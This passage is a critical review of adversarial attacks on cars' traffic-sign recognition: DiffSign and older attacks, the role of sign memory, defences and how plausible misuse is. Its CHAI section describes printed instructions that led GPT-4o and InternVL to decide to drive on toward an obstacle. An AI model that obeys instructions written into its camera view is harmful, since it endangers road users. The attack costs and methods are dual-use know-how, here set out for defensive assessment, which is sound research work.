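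Successive video frames are not independent, though, because they show almost the same view. If every frame on an approach succeeded or failed together, memory would make no difference, and both kinds of attack would succeed with probability p. Real approaches lie between this extreme and full independence. If 20 frames are equivalent to five independent ones, the false sign with p = 10% succeeds 41% of the time instead of 88%, and the hiding attack with p = 90% succeeds 59% of the time instead of 12%. The dashboard does not show how many effectively independent frames an approach contains.

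Success also varies with distance. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works on the far half of the approach and always works on the near half. Its average success rate over all frames is 50%, whether it hides a sign or makes one appear. The hiding attack always fails because the car stores the sign before the attack starts to work, so hiding attacks are limited by the distance at which they work worst. The appearing attack always succeeds because it can rely on the distance at which it works best.

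### The older attacks, recalculated

Wang and colleagues turned this into a way to estimate the effect on a whole system from tests on a detector. They divide an approach of length d into segments of length v · t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the system needs to memorise a sign. If fᵢ is the share of frames in segment i in which the attack works, and there are m segments, the estimates are in essence

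hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

In experiments on cars, a system could memorise a sign within one second. The exact memorisation time is unknown, so the results are averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

When f is 50% in every segment, two segments give 75% for appearing and 25% for hiding, a gap of 50 percentage points. Five segments widen the gap to 93.8 points. (The paper calls these figures minimums, but they are the largest gaps possible for those numbers of segments. The gap shrinks towards zero as f approaches 0% or 100%.)

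They then printed older attacks on the stop sign, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and compared the usual measure, a share of frames, with the new estimate. The "other detectors" are six models that were not used to make the attacks.

| Attack | Detector | Share of frames | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | Surrogate | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding | Surrogate | 87.1% | 45.1% |
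| FTE, hiding | Surrogate | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, hiding | Other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Surrogate | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |
| RP2, appearing | Surrogate | 67.6% | 98.2% |

FTE hid the stop sign from its surrogate detector in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and 74.5% at 25 to 30 metres, but only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. The detector would therefore almost certainly have found the sign as the vehicle approached.

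Measured by share of frames, SIB's hiding attack looks three times as strong as its appearing attack on the surrogate, but by the recalculated estimate the appearing attack is about twice as strong. On the other detectors, the estimate for the appearing attack is about five times as high as for the hiding attack.

These estimates probably exaggerate the effect of memory, because the formula treats every segment of the approach as independent. At t = 0.05 seconds, a 30-metre approach contains roughly 40 to 50 segments, each a single frame from a typical camera. The true rates for a system with memory are likely to lie between the last two columns. The estimates are also calculated for academic detectors, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars themselves.

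Memory could account for much of the low success rate on real cars. The three hiding attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers and 39.1% when Wang and colleagues filmed them. The estimate that accounts for memory is 12.6%. The 7% measured on the cars has a wide uncertainty interval, so it is not reliably different from 12.6%. Other causes, such as training data unlike that of the surrogates, could also have lowered the rate, and the test can't separate their effects from that of memory.

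The estimates also make improvements in attack design look less important. Combining a long-range pattern with a short-range one raised the share of frames in which RP2's appearing attack succeeded from 67.6% to 82.8%, but estimated success over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

By the same reasoning, DiffSign's large lead over NDD in the digital test might shrink on the road. In that test, NDD signs without the word "STOP" succeeded in 15.3% of scenes. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 56% over five independent moments and 96% over 20. Yet in the simulated drives, the car never stopped for an NDD sign in ten runs. The formula would therefore predict braking poorly in that case, probably because the detections are not spread evenly over the approach.

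### DiffSign on two brands

Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on cars from two leading brands. One of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs, so they used posters meant to produce a 5 km/h speed limit and, on another car, a "children crossing" warning. They placed the posters straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past each one ten times on a sunny afternoon. An experimenter in the back seat watched the displays and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared.

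A car that had stored the false sign on one pass might still display it on the next, which could have spoiled this test. Ma and colleagues followed the procedure that Wang and colleagues recommend, moving the car away after each pass and making sure the sign was no longer in its memory. The Tesla test took place before researchers had described this spatial memorisation as a problem for such experiments, so a detection carried over from one print to the next could have gone unnoticed.

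The overall success rate was 97% over "ten runs for each scenario", but the paper doesn't state how many scenarios there were. Two cars and two positions would make four scenarios and 40 passes, but 38 successes would be 95% and 39 would be 97.5%, neither of which rounds to 97%. The smallest total that fits is 30 passes with 29 successes. If there were 30 passes, the 95% interval is about 83% to 99%, but they were repeats with the same cars and posters on one afternoon, so the interval is too narrow to apply to other cars or places.

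A given success rate is also easier to reach per pass than per frame. If the car had five independent chances to detect the poster on each pass, a detector that reported the false sign half the time would produce a success on 97% of passes. With 20 chances, a detector that reported it 16% of the time would be enough. The car's detector could therefore be much harder to fool than the academic ones and still produce the 97% result.

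A car that stores a false sign on nearly every pass would still have a serious weakness, however few frames caused it. As with the speed limit posters in the outdoor tests, it is less clear how adversarial the two signs used on the cars were, and the user study doesn't give separate results for them.

Ma and colleagues report no test of NDD, SIB or an ordinary poster on the same cars. Such a comparison would show how much of the 97% is due to DiffSign and how much to cars that readily report a sign. They acknowledge that two commercial systems and two types of sign are a narrow basis for general claims.

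The test also does not independently confirm the result on the Tesla, because Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-authored all three vehicle studies and Takami Sato worked on two of them. The overlap is no reason to distrust the measurements, and the same group also published the low rate for hiding attacks. But a test by a team with no connection to the method, using its own cars and posters, could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty. Ma and colleagues say they will release their code and images, which would make such a test easier.

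The three results are compatible if false signs and hiding attacks are considered separately. False signs have often succeeded on the few cars tested, while hiding attacks have mostly failed. Memory helps false signs and hinders hiding attacks, but the studies also differ in many other ways, including how the images were made, which cars were tested and the type of sign, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to memory. The most useful experiment would test both kinds of attack on the same car, with images made by the same method for the same sign.

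### From the display to the brakes

A false sign on the display means that the image has fooled the recognition system. Some cars only show the sign to the driver, who may ignore a 5 km/h limit on a main road. Others can use the sign to control their speed. None of the three vehicle studies reports that a car braked or slowed down because of an image.

There is evidence from another kind of attack that a false sign can make a production car stop. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a picture of a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a split second. A Tesla running the Autopilot software of that time detected a stop sign and suddenly stopped in the middle of the road.

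That picture depicted a road sign, and the attack relied on people missing it because it appeared so briefly, so it was not an adversarial image in the sense used for NDD and DiffSign. The demonstration shows what a Tesla could do after a false detection, but not that a strange poster would cause the same detection at a useful distance. In a separate study, Sato and colleagues showed that NDD prints could put a stop sign on a Tesla's display, but a car might treat the two kinds of image differently, for example by detecting one confidently from far away and the other only from a few metres.

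Detection distance is especially important when a car remembers signs. Ma and colleagues argue that spatial memorisation could raise their stop-sign poster's system-level success rate to 100%, even at night, when the detector reported the poster in only 47.8% of frames. This is plausible if success means displaying the sign, because the car needs to detect the poster only once or for a short time. But the night-time detections came mostly at shorter range, where a car may store and display the sign too late to brake for it. A success rate that includes such cases is therefore a poor measure of the risk of a crash.

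A better test would use a car whose driver-assistance functions respond to signs, and would include a real sign and an ordinary poster for comparison. It would record the distance at which the sign first appears on the display and any change in the car's speed.

### What researchers told the manufacturers

Sato and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla before publishing them. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four car models, including the maker of one they had found vulnerable. Advance notice was already common in research on vehicle cameras. The security company McAfee gave Tesla and the camera maker MobilEye 90 days' notice before publishing an earlier study of a camera system used in more than 40 million vehicles.

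The three vehicle studies do not report how the manufacturers replied or whether they changed their software. The results therefore apply to the software versions the researchers tested, and a later update could have made the same images more or less effective.

Wang and colleagues also hid which cars they had tested by publishing a list of five models, only four of which they had tested. Ma and colleagues concealed the brands in their photographs. This protects the companies and their customers while a weakness may still be unfixed, but outsiders can't compare the results by brand, check whether the studies tested any of the same cars, or repeat a test on the model that failed.

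## Tests of defences

A carmaker can defend against false signs by filtering the camera image before the detector runs, adding a program that finds and removes attacks, retraining the detector, or having the car check each sign against other information. Any of these can also make the car miss real signs. A fall in attack success therefore means little without the detection rate for real signs, because a system that never reported any signs would also report no false ones.

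### Filtering the camera image

Filters that blur or compress each image are easy to try because they require no retraining. They work best against attacks that depend on exact pixel values. DiffSign's signs probably depend less on exact pixel values, since they still work after being printed and filmed.

Using YOLOv5 as the detector, Ma and colleagues tested five filters on DiffSign images: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added random noise and two kinds of smoothing. At high strength, all except the reduction in colour levels weakened the attack, but some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that the filters are not practical for cars because a single failure can be serious, but hardly any defence could prevent every failure. A better reason for doubt is that strong filtering also removes detail the detector needs to find distant signs.

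Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested filters against older attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a YOLOv8 model that detects only stop signs, and attacks that make it miss them. Median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, raised mean average precision (mAP) from 70% to 95% on images with random noise. On images altered with FGSM, a simple pixel attack, it raised mAP from 73% to 85%. On images altered with RP2, which its designers intended for printing, it raised mAP only from 89.0% to 89.5%.

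Filters can also make a model less accurate when there is little to remove from the image. Chen and colleagues tested a model from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, that estimates the distance to the car ahead. Random noise alone hardly affected its estimates. After a filter randomly resized and padded the image, the average error for cars 60 to 80 metres away was 24 metres.

A diffusion model can serve as a filter that treats the attack as noise and rebuilds a plausible clean image. This raised mAP on the RP2 images to 94%, higher than with any of the simpler filters. But it took one to two seconds per image, and a car at 40 km/h travels 11 to 22 metres in that time. The filter may also have little effect on a false sign generated by a diffusion model, because the sign already resembles the images the filter produces.

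### Detectors built to find patches

Other defences find the suspicious part of an image and cover it before the main detector runs. Ma and colleagues tested three of these against DiffSign. NAPGuard uses a second object detector trained to find adversarial patches. SAC labels individual pixels as suspicious and masks them. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions that don't resemble clean images.

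With NAPGuard, 83% of the attacks still succeeded, about the same as DiffSign's average without any defence. The rate was 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. The system still detected 97% of genuine signs with NAPGuard, but only 4% with NutNet. A car with NutNet would be about ten times as likely to report a false sign as a real one, which is worse than having no defence. Ma and colleagues give no figure for genuine signs with SAC, so its 58% is hard to judge.

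NutNet's failure is surprising because it had the best average result in a large benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested eleven defences with 94 kinds of patch, nearly all meant to hide people. A real road sign is a flat, bold panel with sharp edges, much like a patch, whereas a person is not. A defence that works well for people may therefore remove the very objects that a sign detector has to find. (Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on DiffSign, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

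The benchmark includes DM-NAP patches, which Lin and colleagues made with a diffusion model, and GNAP patches, which look natural and were made with a GAN. T-SEA and AdvPatch patches are pixel-based and look like noise or abstract patterns. The table gives the detector's average precision for people, and a higher figure means it finds them more reliably. PAD is a slower defence that uses a large segmentation model.

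| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 37% | 49% | 79% | 68% | 74% |
| AdvPatch | 34% | 52% | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| GNAP | 73% | 73% | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| DM-NAP | 71% | 71% | 74% | 81% | 85% |

NAPGuard recovered 43 points against T-SEA but only 3 against DM-NAP, and SAC recovered nothing against either natural-looking patch. This is partly because the natural-looking patches did less damage, which left less to recover. Even with SAC in place, T-SEA did far more harm than DM-NAP. Another reason is that SAC failed to find the natural-looking patches. The overlap between the area it marked and the true patch was 21% for T-SEA and 1% for DM-NAP.

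Earlier researchers thought defences missed natural-looking patches because these had less fine, sharp detail. Zheng and colleagues measured this detail and found little difference between noisy and natural-looking patches. When they compared the patches using FID, the measure of similarity between sets of pictures, the noisy patches resembled one another and the natural-looking ones were further away. A program trained on noisy patches has therefore learned to recognise an appearance that a natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog, doesn't share. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes patch defences in general as still vulnerable to patches and noise unlike those in their training data.

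Training on more varied patches helped, which is consistent with this explanation. After Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on a set that included natural-looking patches, its average precision rose from 71% to 86% against DM-NAP, but only from 84% to 86% against T-SEA. SAC also improved against DM-NAP, from 69% to 76%. The retrained defences also did better against two kinds of patch that were not in the training set, but both were pixel-based, so the results don't show whether NAPGuard would recognise pictures from a diffusion method it had never trained on. Ma and colleagues don't report testing a retrained version on DiffSign.

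An attacker who knows about a defence can also optimise an image to evade it. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks easily defeated SAC, while PAD resisted them well. PAD also did best against DM-NAP in the table, but it takes about 30 seconds per image and often misidentified people as patches in photographs of printed attacks. SAC was the fastest defence, at 44 milliseconds, but that is longer than the gap between frames in ordinary video. DiffSign was not optimised to evade any of these defences, so the 44% and 58% could rise if an attacker did this.

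Two of the eleven defences have a mathematical guarantee, which holds only if patches stay within a set number and size. Even under those conditions, they did worse than NutNet and PAD against T-SEA. Both were also designed to stop patches from hiding an object, not to reject a false object that fills its whole outline.

### Retraining on attack images

Retraining adds nothing to the time a car needs to process an image. The difficulty is that a carmaker can't know which attacks to train on. Chen and colleagues retrained their stop-sign detector on images from one attack at a time and tested it on the others, then repeated this with a mixture of all four. Auto-PGD is a stronger relative of FGSM. These are the mAP figures:

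| Trained on | Tested on random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack images | 70% | 73% | 95% | 89% |
| Random noise | – | 89% | 96% | 84% |
| FGSM | 94% | – | 95% | 88% |
| Auto-PGD | 99% | 86% | – | 86% |
| RP2 | 55% | 41% | 88% | – |
| All four | 91% | 89% | 88% | 82% |

Training on one kind of pixel noise helped with other kinds, but no version of the training helped with RP2, the attack most relevant to printed signs. Chen and colleagues consider mixed training the most balanced defence, but it lowered mAP on RP2 images from 89% to 82%, even though the mixture included such images. Training on RP2 alone made the detector much worse at handling random noise and FGSM. The training sets had only 416 images, so a carmaker with far more data might do better.

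Retraining also made the OpenPilot model less accurate in some conditions. Mixed training cut its average error under Auto-PGD from 34 to 6 metres for cars within 20 metres, but on images with random noise it raised the average error for cars 60 to 80 metres away from almost nothing to 43 metres.

All of these attacks hide a real sign, and none uses a diffusion model. To defend against false signs, the training set would need strange panels labelled as something other than a stop sign, varied enough to cover pictures that nobody has made yet. The adversarially trained classifiers that did badly against latent edits were trained on small pixel changes, so their results are weak evidence of what such a set could achieve. Sato and colleagues describe "robustified" training as only a partial remedy for NDD images.

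### Reading the sign

People rely heavily on the word "STOP" when judging whether something is a stop sign, but detectors hardly use it. Sato and colleagues therefore suggest running a text-recognition program on each detected stop sign and rejecting the sign if the word is missing. On DeepFloyd IF's pictures with altered lettering, this check caught 92% of attacks and wrongly rejected 4% of the pictures it should have accepted.

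When the prompt changed one of the other features, the share of attacks caught fell to as little as 40%. This is probably because the check looks for a change to the word, and a request for a blue or square stop sign leaves the word in place.

Rejecting 4% of real signs is also a high error rate for the road, where real signs vastly outnumber false ones. If one in 10,000 detected stop signs were an attack, the check would reject about 400 real signs for each false one it caught. A car that gets several clear views of a sign could correct some of these errors, but the 4% comes from generated pictures in which the sign is often large. Letters on a distant sign may cover only a few pixels, so the car would have to wait until it was closer or accept the sign without reading it.

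ContraNet, a broader check that other researchers published in 2022, tests whether a picture's content agrees with the label the model gave it. Ma and colleagues report that it detected DiffSign images without text but missed images with text, even some whose lettering people might not be able to read. Their paper's introduction suggests the reverse, that leftover lettering makes images easier for ContraNet to catch. They give no detection rates or false-alarm rate for genuine signs, so the result shows where ContraNet is weak but not how useful it would be in a car.

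Ma and colleagues therefore propose making sign detectors rely more on text. An attacker would then have to include the correct word, and people would recognise the picture as a stop sign, so it would no longer be an adversarial image. Their user study partly supports this, because most people accepted NDD signs with the word "STOP" as real.

Their hand-checked signs are evidence against it. Signs that differed from a real stop sign only in colour or only in shape still carried the word. Only about a third of people recognised these as stop signs, while the detector reported a stop sign in about two-thirds of scenes. A detector that relied mainly on the word might be fooled even more often. The ContraNet result raises another problem, because a model may treat marks as text even when people can't read them.

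The proposal also suits some signs better than others. A "children crossing" sign may have no words, and DiffSign's imitation of one worked against a production car. Stop signs carry different words in different countries. A detector that requires the word may also miss a real sign when a branch or sticker covers a letter, which would make hiding attacks easier. Ma and colleagues did not test a detector of this kind.

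In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé trained classifiers to match pictures of signs with written descriptions, a method they call LAMDA. They tested it on two collections of road signs with shadows, natural-light interference and printed patches. LAMDA was the only one of ten methods that improved resistance in every combination of attack, model and collection. The largest gains were 12.5 points against shadows and 13.2 against natural light. Accuracy on unaltered signs stayed the same or rose in nearly all cases, so LAMDA largely avoids the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy. These attacks all disguise real signs, so the tests don't show whether LAMDA can reject a panel that isn't a sign.

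### Systems that follow written signs

A program that compares one expected word with one label can reject a real sign by mistake, but it can't follow instructions written in an image. A large vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can read any text in view and may treat it as an instruction. Researchers have begun to use such models to make decisions for drones and cars.

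In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested whether written signs could change the decisions of models used in drones and driving. They searched for signs that would work across different views of a scene. The highest success rates were 95.5% for a system that identifies objects from a drone, 81.8% for a driving system and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land.

They also printed signs and photographed them from a robotic vehicle with an obstacle directly ahead, where the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an openly available model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42% respectively. These rates count decisions on photographs, not crashes. In one example, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision, but its decision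 was still to proceed.

The signs in this study carry instructions that people can also read, so they are not adversarial images in the sense used for NDD and DiffSign. The attack works because the model acts on an instruction from a stranger. A vision-language model might well recognise that a blue panel is not a stop sign, but a carmaker that gave it control of the car for that reason would expose the car to attacks that use written instructions.

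Removing all text from the camera image would stop the attack, but Burbano and colleagues point out that it would also remove legitimate messages, such as a sign held up by a road worker. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction may work in a household, but not on a public street. They argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation, but they leave designing and testing such a defence to later work.

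### Checks by the whole vehicle

A car can also compare a detected sign with information from outside the camera image. The evidence for these checks is indirect, because it comes from work on other problems.

Detailed digital maps already record the positions and types of road signs, so a car could give less weight to a stop sign that isn't on its map. But it would still need to obey temporary signs at roadworks and new signs not yet on the map. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) describes a way to keep maps current by combining detections from many vehicles, each of which may miss or misread signs. This works well when the cars make different mistakes, but an adversarial poster could cause the same mistake in every car with the same software. If the poster stayed up long enough, the false sign might be added to the map.

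Other sensors help more against some false objects than against others. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, cites several systems that look for inconsistencies across space and time, including PhyScout, designed to detect false sensor signals. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could show that an apparent object in the road is only a projected image. A printed poster is a physical panel, so the lidar would confirm that something is there. It might show that the panel is square, but not that the word or colour on it is wrong.

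Agreement over time is easier to analyse. Many cars remember a sign after very few detections, which helps false signs. A carmaker could instead require at least k detections out of n chances. If each chance succeeds independently with probability p, the car accepts the sign with probability

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j chances out of n. The table applies this to 20 chances, using the average rates from the digital test for NDD signs without "STOP" (15%) and DiffSign (83%), and an assumed 95% for a clearly visible real sign.

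| Detections required | NDD without "STOP" | DiffSign | Real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 17% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Requiring detections in more frames would stop most weak attacks with little effect on the detection of clearly visible signs, but it would hardly affect DiffSign. Real frames are not independent, so a poster that works well from one direction could pass even the strictest rule. The rule would also delay the car's response to real signs. This would do the most harm at night or in rain, when a detector may get only a few good views before the junction.

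## What the evidence says about misuse

Adversarial images from diffusion models are a danger on the road only if several conditions hold. Many people must be able to make them, and the images must fool systems that their makers had no access to. People must either fail to notice the images or leave them in place. A car must then act on the false sign and hurt someone as a result. The evidence for these conditions gets weaker roughly in that order.

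### From a picture to a crash

Almost anyone can make an image with a text prompt alone. Sato and colleagues printed theirs for the Tesla test on an ordinary printer and joined the sheets with transparent tape. But most of these images don't work. In the road scenes that Xing and colleagues used, images with every feature changed fooled the detectors only about 7% of the time. DiffSign's signs work far more often, but making them takes programming and some knowledge of machine learning.

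There is good evidence that adversarial images can be easy to make and that they can transfer, but the evidence for each claim comes mostly from different images. Combining the ease of NDD with the success rate of DiffSign therefore overstates the risk. This separation between ease and transfer may not last, because an expert has to make a working image only once before anyone can print the file.

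The evidence on closed systems comes from very few cars. Many more could be exposed, since Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered sign recognition. But of the four car models they tested, only two could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, so a false sign of one kind would affect only part of the traffic.

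Nobody has tested whether people on the road notice these images. Most participants in the DiffSign user study thought its signs were unlikely to appear in daily life, which suggests that they would not easily pass as ordinary posters. Being noticed matters more for an attack meant to last weeks than for one meant to last ten minutes, because someone has more time to take the poster down.

A car may also detect a false sign but not act on it. According to *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the systems that choose a car's actions often combine several models with conventional control software and modules that use GPS. Any of these might outweigh one wrong detection. In the manuals and websites of 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, however, Wang and colleagues found no mention of any source of information besides the camera. Manuals leave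 out a lot, so this is only weak evidence that the cars have nothing to check a sign against. For images made with diffusion models, the only published evidence that a car would stop comes from ten simulated drives.

The claim that someone would get hurt has the least support. A false stop is dangerous mainly for whoever is behind. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, but the second driver starts braking τ seconds after the first car does. To avoid a collision, the gap between them must be at least

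g = v · τ.

If two cars are travelling at 40 km/h and brake equally hard, but the second starts braking 1.5 seconds after the first, it needs a gap of about 17 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and the second can brake at 7, a gap of about 6 metres is enough. The danger therefore depends heavily on how hard the first car brakes, and nobody has published a measurement of how hard a real car brakes in response to an NDD or DiffSign image.

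### Cost and skill

Ma and colleagues report that DiffSign took 27 minutes to generate an attack using an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 47 minutes for SIB and 63 for FTE, two older pixel-based attacks run on the same machine. They attribute the shorter time to the natural robustness of generated images, which need fewer simulated changes of angle and distance during optimisation.

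Hardware is a minor obstacle, because cloud companies rent out such processors by the hour. Expertise is a bigger one, because an attacker needs a surrogate detector and software that can pass the detector's feedback back through the image generator. A suitable detector for stop signs is free to download, but Ma and colleagues had to train their own for speed limit signs.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how hard it is to turn a published attack into a working one. They chose GRAPHITE, which computes stickers that make a classifier misread a real sign. It does not use a diffusion model. Their version succeeded in 75% of simulated views, close to the 78% they list for the original. When they replaced the simulated views with a different set, the rate fell to 55%.

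They then simulated what might go wrong with a real sticker and a real camera. The success rate was 70% with only slight blur and noise. It fell to between 7% and 18% when they combined a small error in placing the sticker, a shift in its colours, and changes in brightness, saturation and perspective. In a laboratory test with stickers on a real stop sign, a small change in the camera angle changed the result. Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks are not easy to carry out on real roads without a lot of resources and knowledge.

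This is useful evidence because the two had relevant expertise and no attack of their own to promote. But they tested one attack with limited time, and a sticker that must sit in exactly the right place on a real sign fails more easily than a poster that is itself the false sign. Other experts have had more success. Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE without public code but with advice from the original researchers, and matched or came close to the published success rates on the surrogates. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since 2023, which has probably made published methods easier to rebuild.

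*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a paper by Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, describes a more recent attack that uses an infrared torch and a printed transparent film to project a pattern onto a real traffic sign. People can't see the pattern, but many car cameras detect it because they lack an infrared filter. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials in some conditions, and it also worked from a car moving at up to 30 km/h.

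| Method | What the attacker needs | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only image | An image generator and a printer | A few seconds per picture |
| DiffSign | Programming, a surrogate detector and a powerful processor | 27 minutes of computing |
| SIB | The same, without an image generator | 47 minutes of computing |
| FTE | The same, without an image generator | 63 minutes of computing |
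| Infrared projection | A real sign, a torch, printed film and the classifier's output scores | Under $50 and tens of seconds to set up |

In the last column, the infrared figures cover equipment and set-up, while the others cover only making the image. None includes the time to write and debug the software. The attacker also needs repeated access to the target classifier's scores while designing the infrared pattern. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the scores through a debug interface, but not every car owner could do this.

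### What a generator adds to simpler sabotage

Someone could disrupt traffic without a diffusion model. A counterfeit stop sign would fool most detectors and most drivers, and a bag over a real sign would hide it from all of them. The memory that protects cars against hiding attacks would not help against the bag, because the car would never have detected the sign.

There are also crude ways to mislead only the car. In Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, a journalist recalls fooling a Mazda's sign recognition with some markers. The Drive's *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* describes cars that stopped at varying distances from junctions, apparently because of the sign's size. Though these are anecdotes, they support the principle, which Hamon and Junklewitz take from the security literature, that an attack is unlikely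 if an easier one has the same effect.

Unlike a counterfeit stop sign, which gives every driver a reason to slow down, an adversarial image slows only the car that misreads it, so the driver behind has no warning. This selectivity is the best reason to treat adversarial images as a separate risk. The infrared attack is also selective, and much harder to see, but it needs a real sign to alter, so it can't make a car detect a stop sign where there is no sign.

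Ma and colleagues claim that disguising the pictures as logos or graffiti has further advantages for an attacker. The pictures should arouse less suspicion, and they could appear on many ordinary surfaces, so the attacker would not have to tamper with official signs. If a car braked in response, the attacker could say that the picture was only art.

Arguably, none of this requires a diffusion model. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) had already altered advertisements and logos so that a classifier would identify them as traffic signs. Someone who wants an excuse could even use a picture that openly shows a stop sign, since at least one Tesla has stopped repeatedly for such a picture on a billboard. A diffusion model makes the disguise more attractive and lets people without technical skill attempt it. This change is real but modest as long as the easiest images to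 make are also the least reliable.

The argument about scale has a similar weakness. Someone still has to put up each copy of a picture by hand, as with a counterfeit sign, even though one picture might fool every car with the same software and a generator can produce endless variants, so a carmaker can't simply block a list of known pictures. Hamon and Junklewitz say their assessment would change substantially for an attack on a whole fleet, but their example is an attacker who gains remote access to the cars or to the servers that update them, and a poster doesn't give that access.

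Ma and colleagues also write that their images "do not violate traffic regulations", which is too confident as a general claim. In the United States, the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that many states have followed, prohibits unauthorised signs in view of a highway that imitate or resemble official ones. A court might have to decide whether a picture resembles a stop sign if only a computer classifies it as one. Laws against endangering others could also apply where a prosecutor can prove intent. The disguise would make intent harder to prove, but records of the attacker's prompts or of tests against a detector could prove it.

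### Cases on public roads

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using an adversarial image, from a diffusion model or any other source, to attack cars in public traffic. In several cases, cars have misread pictures that were not meant to fool them.

SoraNews24 (2018) collected photographs from Honda drivers whose dashboards showed a "Do Not Enter" sign near restaurants of the Japanese ramen chain Tenkaippin. The chain's logo is a red disc with a white brushstroke across it, much like the real sign. One car was in the restaurant's car park. Honda knows about this kind of error. A manual on ManualsLib warns that the system may display signs that don't exist when it detects similar signboards.

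Tesla's cars have also acted on recognition errors, as well as displaying them. In 2020, a Tesla mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, reports that the car slowed down and stopped. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives a fuller account, in which the car slowed on a 40-mph road and then carried on. Burger King built an advertising campaign around the mistake, and The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) called the campaign irresponsible.

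The billboard case is the most relevant. In 2021, Andy Weedman's Model 3 kept braking on the same stretch of road, and Futurism reports that he traced this to a stop sign printed on a billboard. According to Jalopnik, the billboard showed the sign next to a police officer who would have been 20 feet tall, so the car's software evidently did not use the rest of the picture to distinguish the printed sign from a real one.

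All these pictures also looked like signs to people, so they are not adversarial images. But production cars have slowed or stopped for flat pictures on ordinary roads, and no test has shown this with a diffusion-made image. The reports describe no injuries. They come from owners' videos and concern software from 2021 or earlier, when Tesla's stop-sign function was still a beta feature that owners had to switch on.

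The lack of reported malicious cases is some, but not strong, evidence that such attacks are rare. A driver whose car brakes for no obvious reason will probably blame the software, and the poster that caused it may be gone by the time anyone investigates. But car owners did notice and publicize the burger sign and the billboard. An image that stopped many cars in the same place would probably be noticed too, though one that worked only once or twice might not be.

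### Surveillance and other safety systems

People have a clearer motive to hide from cameras than to stop strangers' cars, and they can wear the image themselves. But person-hiding patches made with diffusion models often work poorly on detectors other than the surrogate, and the wearer usually can't find out which detector a camera uses.

A detector gets many chances to spot a person wearing an adversarial patch, as it does with a road sign that someone has tried to hide, so a system that raises an alarm after one detection is hard to evade. Occasional misses could be a bigger problem for a system that counts people or tracks them from frame to frame. The patch also doesn't hide the wearer from a guard watching the screen.

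There is hardly any evidence about other safety systems, such as industrial robots or camera-based smoke alarms. Many of these systems use similar detectors, so they could well have the same basic weakness. To exploit it, an attacker would need to put a picture in front of the camera, and far fewer people can do that in a locked factory than on a public road.

### Who has a duty to act

Carmakers have the clearest duties. UN Regulation 155, which the EU, Japan and other countries use to approve new vehicle types, requires each maker to run a cybersecurity management system. The maker must assess and reduce the risks to its vehicles, and keep watching for new attacks after selling them. The EU has applied this to all new vehicles since July 2024.

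The regulation's examples of threats mostly concern communications, software updates and tampering with hardware, so whether a poster in front of a working camera counts as a cyber threat is open to interpretation. A carmaker that researchers have warned would at least find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the risk. Misreadings that nobody intended fit better under ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without a fault in the car.

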